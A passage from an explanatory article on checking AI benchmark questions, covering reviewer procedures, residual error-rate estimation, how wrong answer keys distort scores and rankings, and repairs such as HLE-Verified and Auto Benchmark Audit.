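The two sides also explain their figures differently. FutureHouse blames the rule that models had to fail each question, and notes that reviewers had to do little checking. The organisers say the disagreement is similar to that on other well-known benchmarks, and that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. Both explanations are plausible, but neither side is neutral, since the organisers are defending their exam and FutureHouse builds tools for searching the literature.

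### Eighty-eight seconds with a model's report in view

For *AgentHop*, seven graduate students from Park and colleagues' own research group read all 1,078 questions that survived the automated filters. All seven studied computer science, which matched the field of the papers, and five were PhD students. They volunteered and got a 30-minute introduction with worked examples.

One student read each question. The screen showed the question, its four options, links to the papers and a report by GPT-5.4, which had also written the question. The report split the recorded answer into claims and stated whether the cited papers supported each one. The student judged whether the question was clear, whether the evidence supported the answer, and whether the labels pointing to the relevant sections were accurate.

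Students were to spend at most three minutes on a question and flag it if they needed longer. The median review took 88 seconds, excluding 187 reviews of more than five minutes, which Park and colleagues treated as breaks. Some of those may have been careful readings, so the true median could be slightly higher.

In 88 seconds, a student can compare a claim with a passage but can't read two papers, so they have to rely on the report to find the right passage and list the right claims. If GPT-5.4 misread a paper when it wrote the question, it could easily misread it again in the report, and the student would then see a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. Nobody reviewed the same questions without the report, so the report's effect on the reviews is unknown.

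The students flagged 116 questions, or 11%. The lead author reread these, removed 35 and kept the other 81 with the flag on record.

| Reason for removal | Questions |
|---|---|
| The stored text of a paper was missing or garbled | 12 |
| A cited paper contributed too little | 6 |
| The question was trivial or poor | 6 |
| The answer didn't address what the question asked | 6 |
| Other faults, one of each kind | 5 |

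The last group includes an incorrect number and a question with a second defensible answer. Very few of the 35 removals were for a plain factual error in the answer. The consensus filter may have already caught most of these errors, or they may be impossible to spot in a quick reading.

The review seems to have missed some faults. Afterwards, the lead author reread 72 section labels that a cross-check had questioned and found that 53 needed a change. Many were only misnamed headings, but five more questions had to be removed because the stored papers didn't contain usable evidence.

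Park and colleagues had one student review each question instead of having two review a smaller set. With seven volunteers, this was a reasonable choice, and it probably removed more bad questions than a smaller double review would have. However, nobody can tell how often a second student would have reached the same verdict.

### Three postgraduates and a kappa of 0.45

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, drew 50 conceptual and 50 computational questions at random from their set and had three postgraduate researchers who work on AI for science judge every one independently. A question passed a test if at least two of the three researchers passed it.

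| Test | Conceptual | Computational |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports the question and its reasoning | 98% | 86% |
| The answer is correct and unique | 94% | 94% |
| There is no shortcut around the evidence | 82% | 96% |

Looking at each check separately makes the questions seem better than they are. Of the 50 conceptual questions, one failed on evidence, three on the answer and nine on shortcuts. Between 9 and 13 had at least one fault, depending on how much these failures overlap, so only 74–82% passed every check. For the computational questions, the range is 76–86%.

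The sample is also small. Three failures in 50 is a rate of 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%.

To measure how far the raters agreed, Zheng and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of rating pairs that agree, and $\bar P_e$ is the share that would agree if the raters assigned the same overall number of passes and fails at random. The result was 0.45, which Zheng and colleagues call moderate.

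Suppose 90% of the individual ratings were passes, which would fit the results above. Two random ratings would then agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 means that the real ones agreed about 90% of the time. That sounds high, but most of the agreement is on questions that nearly everyone passed. When one rater failed a question on some test, the chance that another rater failed it too was only

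$$0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.9 \approx 0.5$$

A builder would therefore get a rather different list of bad questions depending on which of these raters they hired. A high kappa wouldn't prove the ratings right either, since raters with the same training can all miss the same fault.

### What non-specialists can certify

A careful graduate student from a neighbouring field can confirm that a passage contains a claim, that the answer addresses the question, that the text isn't garbled and that the arithmetic works. In *AgentHop*, removing the 12 questions with broken text did not require deep knowledge of the subject.

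Reviewers without specialist knowledge can check an answer against its source, but they are much less able to judge whether a second answer is also valid, whether specialists still trust the source, or whether the answer depends on a convention the question doesn't state. In the vitamin question, any reader could confirm that the cited paper gives −4.3 kcal/mol, but a reviewer would need to know protein binding to ask whether that energy came from a laboratory measurement or a computer prediction.

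The definition of "correct" in Zheng and colleagues' review partly reflects this limit. An answer passed if the question and its evidence guaranteed it, so an answer taken faithfully from a mistaken paper would pass. Seven computational questions failed on evidence but only three failed on the answer, so at least four answers passed even though the cited paper didn't contain a suitable model.

The label "expert-verified" suggests that someone established that the answer was true, even when the reviewers did less. Builders could avoid much of this confusion by describing what the reviewers did. Readers can evaluate a statement such as "Graduate students compared each answer with the cited papers."

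### Several rounds with working scientists

Liu, Ho and colleagues describe a far more demanding review in *LifeSciBench*. For the benchmark, 173 scientists wrote 750 life-science tasks and rubrics averaging 25 criteria each. Every writer had a PhD and at least two years of experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry.

Each accepted task went through at least two rounds of expert review and an average of six automated review cycles, and could be revised any number of times. Reviewers checked the facts, looked for overstated or overly general claims, and made sure the rubric didn't require anything the question hadn't asked for. They also rejected tasks that needed only memory or a simple lookup.

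A task needed either a verifiable answer or agreement from at least 90% of the domain experts, which means all of them if there were fewer than ten. This rule is sensible for a benchmark whose responses must be graded, but it may exclude some important questions on which good scientists disagree.

A separate group of 453 experts then rated the tasks. They averaged 12 years' experience, and 97% had a doctorate or equivalent. Nearly all (96.5%) agreed that the tasks had a sound basis in evidence, data or expert consensus. The share who strongly agreed was 77.1%, the lowest of the four "strongly agree" figures.

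These ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble real work, but weaker evidence that the rubrics are right, because a scientist can find a task realistic and well sourced without checking all 25 criteria. The earlier rounds of fact-checking probably removed more errors. An outside audit like FutureHouse's would be the best way to find out how many remain.

### A stronger procedure

A builder could combine the best parts of these reviews as follows:

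1. Match each question with a specialist in its subfield, and let them decline it. The manganese question should go to someone who studies metal-containing enzymes.
2. Have the specialist answer the question before seeing the key, the explanation or any model's report. They can search the literature, and should note any other reading of the question.
3. Show them the key and sources. They check each passage, look for corrections and contrary papers, and decide whether a different answer is also defensible.
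4. Have a second specialist do the same without seeing the first one's verdict.
5. Ask both for a written reason and the source that supports it, even when they approve the question.
6. Give any disagreement to a third specialist, who reads the evidence instead of counting votes. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, hold the question back.

Having reviewers answer before they see the key matters because a plausible key is hard to ignore. A chemist who has read that the answer is "manganese" will tend to look for reasons why it is right, whereas one who starts from the question may wonder whether the crystal picked up the wrong metal. The attempt needs a time limit, perhaps 30 minutes, and running out of time is not evidence against the key.

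The third specialist needs the written reasons because a bare "I disagree" gives them nothing to check. They can look up a reason such as "a 2021 correction identifies the metal as iron". The question's writer should also be able to reply, as in the exam organisers' audits, since the writer may know of a source that both reviewers missed, but someone else should make the final decision.

Zhai and colleagues followed a similar plan when they rechecked Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged the question, answer and explanation separately, several frontier models attempted each question repeatedly, and internal experts weighed the specialists' judgments and the models' attempts. Two teams independently proposed repairs for questions they thought they could fix. If nobody could settle a question, Zhai and colleagues recorded the kind of specialist needed so that someone else could continue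 the work.

A builder can also test the reviewers by mixing in, say, 20 questions with deliberately wrong answer keys. If the reviewers catch 12, the process misses a good share of errors, which a kappa score can't reveal. The planted errors should be subtle, such as a missing condition or an outdated value, because a reviewer will catch an absurd answer even in 88 seconds.

### What it costs for 1,000 questions

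The main obstacle is the price. Suppose each specialist needs 45 minutes per question, including the blind attempt, and charges $100 an hour. Suppose also that automated checks have flagged 200 of the 1,000 questions. The two specialists disagree on 40% of the flagged questions and 10% of the rest, and each disagreement takes a third specialist 30 minutes. All of these figures are assumptions except the *AgentHop* average of 97 seconds in the first row.

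| Review | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, 97 seconds per question | 27 | $2,700 |
| One reader, five minutes per question | 83 | $8,300 |
| Full procedure for the 200 flagged questions and 100 others | 495 | $49,500 |
| Full procedure for all 1,000 questions | 1,580 | $158,000 |

By comparison, Park and colleagues spent about $700 on model calls to generate and filter questions, ending with a set of 1,011. A full review would cost more than 200 times as much. A team that chose a pipeline to save money may be reluctant to pay that, but without specialists it has mostly moved the expense from writing questions to finding the wrong ones.

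The targeted review in the third row is usually the best compromise. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 questions are faulty, 40 of them are among the 200 flagged, and the specialists catch 90% of the faulty questions they review. The targeted review would find about 38 faulty questions, at roughly $1,300 each. Reviewing all 1,000 would find 54, but the extra 16 would cost almost $7,000 each. That could still be worth paying for a benchmark that many laboratories will use for years.

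The checks that flag questions for expert review should fail in different ways. Good candidates for review are questions where independent solvers agree on an answer that differs from the key, those with a claim that an entailment judge rejected, and those whose answer depends on a single source. A graduate student can first remove garbled or badly worded questions, so that specialists don't spend 45 minutes on ones that anyone could reject.

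The 100 other questions need to be a random sample of the 800 that passed every automated check, so that specialists can catch errors that the models share and therefore don't flag. In this example, the specialists would find only two or three faults in the sample. If they found ten, the builder would know that the automated checks were missing too many errors and that specialists needed to review the remaining 700 questions too.

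Reviewers shouldn't know whether a question was marked as suspicious or passed every check. They will look harder for a fault if they know it is suspicious, and they may approve it too quickly if they know it passed.

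## Estimating and repairing the errors that remain

Some faulty questions will get past every check, so a builder has to estimate how many are left. The simplest way is to have specialists thoroughly check a random sample of the finished set. The share of the sample they find faulty is an estimate of the residual error rate, which is the share of the whole set that is still faulty.

### Estimating from a random sample

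If specialists find 6 faulty questions in a random sample of 100, the best estimate of the error rate is 6%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 13%. A set of 1,000 questions could therefore contain about 20 to 130 faulty ones. Checking 400 questions and finding 24 faulty ones would narrow the interval to about 4% to 9%, but would take four times as much work.

Correcting the six faulty questions barely improves the set, because the other 900 would still contain about 54 faulty ones if the error rate is the same. The builder has to work out what caused the faults, such as a parser that drops footnotes. The next steps are to recheck every question the same cause could have affected and then draw a new sample.

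The error rate among flagged questions can't replace this estimate. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 40 of the 200 flagged questions and 20 of the other 800 are faulty. The error rate is 20% among flagged questions but 6% overall, so quoting the first figure would overstate the overall rate more than threefold. That figure also leaves out the 20 faulty questions that the checks missed, which remain after the builder repairs the other 40.

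If specialists then find 3 faulty questions in a random sample of 100 unflagged ones, the best estimate is that 24 of all 800 unflagged questions are faulty, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 68.

These intervals allow for chance, but not for errors that reviewers miss. Missed errors can make a large difference, as they did in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update released that June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total.

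The set had changed since 2024, and some of the corrections may have been minor, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is so large that the 2024 reviewers probably missed many errors. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors that a builder plants to test them, and they also find 6 real errors, that suggests the true count is about 7.5.

### When an audit finds no errors

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites existing mathematics problems. For each problem, an LLM writes a question template, a program that picks new values for it, and a second program that computes the answer. The second program must also reproduce the original problem's known answer.

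Six auditors with PhDs in science or mathematics solved 220 of the resulting questions without seeing the code, and accepted all of them. Eleven only restated the original problem, which left 209 new variants with no errors. If the true error rate were $p$ and the variants were independent, the chance of finding no errors would be $(1-p)^{209}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/209} \approx 1.4\%$$

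so Cheng and colleagues give 1.4% as the upper bound, with 95% confidence. For a quick estimate, a builder can divide 3 by the number of questions checked.

However, the variants are not fully independent, because some come in pairs that share an answer program, and one bad program could make both wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the bound to 2.0%. A pipeline that reads papers needs the same adjustment. If it wrote ten questions from paper B and misread the paper, all ten could be wrong, so the builder should count them as one or sample papers instead of questions.

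The low error rate also depends on having a known answer to test the program against. Cheng and colleagues made harder problems by changing the calculation, which removes that test. An LLM judge checked these answers instead, but the auditors initially accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 problems (75.4%). They found ambiguous wording, values that made a problem trivial, and programs that mishandled boundary cases. Repairs raised the share of usable problems to 95.1%. No program could compute the answer to the manganese question, so its builder shouldn't assume an error rate as low as 2%.

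### What wrong keys do to scores

Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on questions with correct keys, $e$ the share of wrong keys, and $m$ the chance that the model matches a wrong key. Its expected score is

$$S = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and two models each match those keys 5% of the time. If the models' true accuracies are 95% and 90%, their scores are

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$$

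$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 81.5\%$$

Both models score well below their true accuracy, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. A model that answered every question correctly would score exactly 90%, the highest score possible without matching any wrong keys. A model that scored 93% would have to match at least 30% of the wrong keys, which would suggest that it had memorised the answers or made the same mistakes as the question-writer.

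Humanity's Last Exam may be close to this point. If the share of wrong answer keys equalled the organisers' 15.4% disagreement rate, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% would then imply a true accuracy of about 88% if it matched none of the wrong keys, or 84% if it matched a fifth of them. These estimates are rough, because some of the disputed keys are probably right.

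Wrong keys can't reverse a ranking if every model matches them equally often, apart from chance. They can when a weaker model matches more of them. With 10% wrong keys, suppose model A has a true accuracy of 92% and matches 5% of the wrong keys, while model B has a true accuracy of 91% and matches 25%. Model A scores 83.3% and model B scores 84.4%. In general, B overtakes A when

$$e\,(m_B - m_A) > (1-e)(a_A - a_B)$$

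This could happen if B had trained on leaked keys, or if B came from the same family as the LLM that wrote the questions. With 10% wrong keys, A's true lead of 5 points would reverse only if B's rate of matching the wrong keys were more than 45 percentage points higher than A's.

Errors that cluster in one subject can also reverse a ranking. Suppose half the questions are about chemistry and half about history, 30% of the chemistry keys are wrong, and no model matches a wrong key. Model A's true accuracy is 95% in chemistry and 85% in history, and model B's is 83% and 95%. A's true average is higher, 90% to 89%, but with the wrong keys B scores higher, 76.6% to 75.8%.

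The error bars on a leaderboard usually don't account for wrong answer keys. The *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so models at 46.50% and 44.52% share second place. This keeps readers from making too much of small differences, but the intervals reflect the limited number of questions, and adding more questions doesn't correct a wrong key.

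### How HLE-Verified repaired the exam

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues released HLE-Verified, a rechecked version of the exam. They first tested whether each of the 2,500 questions was usable as written, and 668 passed. They then repaired and certified another 1,143. They allowed only repairs that preserved what the question was meant to test, and only in fields where other experts could reproduce the answer, such as mathematics and chemistry. The remaining 689 went into the uncertain group.

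Some repairs changed the answer. One medical question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, and the answer key listed the reticular formation as the site of the damage. The corrected answer is the midbrain. Other repairs changed the question, as in a chemistry problem whose conditions were impossible to satisfy until the team corrected its molecular masses.

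Model accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points on average across the full set, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer. The table shows percentage scores for six of the models on text-only questions.

| Model | Full set, before | Full set, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
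| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

For most models, the gain on the full set is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. This implies that the team changed the wording or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions. The number of wrong answer keys is smaller, because some edits only fixed notation. In some of the 1,143 repaired questions, only the explanation was wrong, which doesn't affect scores.

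The repairs didn't change the models' ranking on the full set, but on the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Before the repairs, models also looked more overconfident than they were, because some of their confident, correct answers were marked wrong.

### Whether repair favours the models that guided it

Zhai and colleagues gave an LLM the question, the old answer, the explanation and earlier model responses, and had it propose a correction. Another LLM chose among three candidate repairs or rejected them all, with instructions to reject rather than invent. Human experts made the final decision, and the team didn't treat agreement among models as proof, but seeing several models give the same answer may still make an expert more inclined to accept it.

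The scores fit this concern but don't prove it. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.1 scored about 24% on the questions that the team left alone and 43% on the ones it changed, while Gemini 3 Pro scored about 48% on both. The weaker models may have done better on the changed questions because the new keys match common model answers. But correct repairs could also produce this pattern, because the exam's difficulty filter also let in easy questions with wrong keys, and these would be easy again after repair.

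The process shows little sign of having favoured one developer. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, yet Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points on the full set, less than most of the other models. This comparison can't detect an advantage that all the models share.

A builder who repairs only the questions on which models disagree with the answer key biases the benchmark more directly. Suppose the key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the model guiding the repairs gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of them. The repairs can fix the other 80, but the model will keep its undeserved credit for those 20. A rival that answers them correctly will be marked wrong and lose two percentage points. Zhai and colleagues reduced this risk by having experts screen every question.

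To test for bias, a builder could have specialists answer a random sample of the repaired questions without seeing the old key, the new key or any model's answer. If the specialists' answers often differ from the new key while the models' answers match it, the models probably influenced the repairs too much. The builder could also use the sample to estimate the residual error rate, which Zhai and colleagues don't report for their certified questions.

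### Auto Benchmark Audit

Having experts recheck every question is slow, so some researchers have tried to automate the work. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) describe Auto Benchmark Audit, released in May, in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. One agent downloads a benchmark and puts the files for each task in a standard format. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects the files and reports any problems, with evidence and a suggested fix.

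The agent looks for problems in the instructions, the software environment and the marking, including wrong answer keys. It judges severity by estimating whether most of five experienced people in the field, given only the task's prompt, could produce an answer that would be marked correct. An issue is minor if it is a gap they could close with some work, and major if no expertise could close the gap or the marking doesn't fit the question. Difficulty doesn't count as an issue if the task is clear.

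Wang and colleagues ran the system on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major issues in 25.7% and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The 25.7% includes problems other than wrong answer keys. In the science benchmarks, for example, 69% of the issues were in the instructions, and just over a quarter were in the marking.

Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% of them fully correct, or 91% if partly correct findings count. The system also misses problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 issues, and the system found 14 of them (67%) when it could also read records of agents attempting the tasks. A builder who knows both rates can estimate the true share of faulty tasks:

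$$\frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are right}}{\text{share of faults found}} = \frac{0.257 \times 0.73}{0.67} \approx 28\%$$

The false alarms and the misses happen to nearly cancel here. But the two rates come from different benchmarks and different versions of the audit, so the 28% only illustrates the method. Builders would have to measure both rates on their own questions.

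The system found major issues in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 5 of the 198 graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond, so it doesn't flag questions just because they are difficult. Auditing Humanity's Last Exam cost about $0.61 per question, or roughly $1,500 for all 2,500. The system is therefore a cheap way to choose which questions specialists should review, but it doesn't replace their review.

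Removing flagged tasks can change a leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, an agent from EPAM scored 76.8% and one from Sonar scored 74.8%. When tasks with major or minor issues were removed, Sonar's agent moved ahead of EPAM's, 88.0% to 87.5%. The top three agents kept their places.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The exam's organisers paid people to report errors until March 2025 and finalised the set of 2,500 questions in April. FutureHouse published its audit in July, too late to change that set. Later corrections go into HLE-Rolling, a separate version that the Center for AI Safety updates using community feedback, internal checks and outside experts. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, researchers can move to this version when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

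The version released on 17 September 2026 also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. This keeps the test useful for comparing strong models, but it can raise the error rate. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong keys, and the builder replaces 200 easy questions, all with correct keys, with 200 hard ones, 20 of which have wrong keys. The set now has 70 wrong keys. Each replacement also leaves fewer private questions for detecting memorisation.

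HLE-Diamond is a smaller version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a 10% weight in the company's overall index of model ability. A smaller set takes less work to check thoroughly, but its scores are less precise. At a score of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 points with 1,000 questions and 1.8 points with 2,500. The lost precision is worth accepting if the smaller set has far fewer wrong keys, because testing more questions doesn't remove the bias that wrong keys cause.

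Scores on the original exam, HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond aren't interchangeable, so anyone who reports one should name the version and its date.

### What to publish with the questions

Readers can judge a benchmark's reliability only if its builders publish how they made and checked the questions. The entries below are invented examples for a set of 1,000 questions.

| What to publish | Example |
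|---|---|
| Sources for each question | The identifier of paper B and the exact sentence that names manganese |
| Rejections at each stage | 4,000 drafts: 900 failed the source check, 1,700 were too easy, 400 failed expert review |
| Audit design | 100 questions drawn at random from the final set. Two specialists answered each one before seeing the key, and caught 16 of 20 planted errors. |
| Estimated error rate | 6 of 100 faulty, 95% interval 2% to 13%, before allowing for missed errors |
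| Version history | Version 1.1 corrects 14 keys and removes 6 questions, listed by number. Version 1.0 stays available. |
| How to report a fault | A public form, a named person who decides, and a reply within 30 days |

The rejection counts matter because a strict difficulty filter raises the share of wrong answer keys among the questions that remain. The form for reporting errors has to stay open after release because stronger models and new papers will keep exposing them.

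Publishing everything can put answers and source passages into training data. Epoch AI has made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public, which protects the rest but prevents most outsiders from checking them. A builder could publish full records for part of the set, keep the rest private, and let a few independent specialists audit a random sample of the private questions.

After a correction, the builder also has to update old scores. If only the answer key changed, the builder can regrade the models' saved responses. If the wording changed, the models have to answer the new question, and any model that is no longer available can't get a comparable score.
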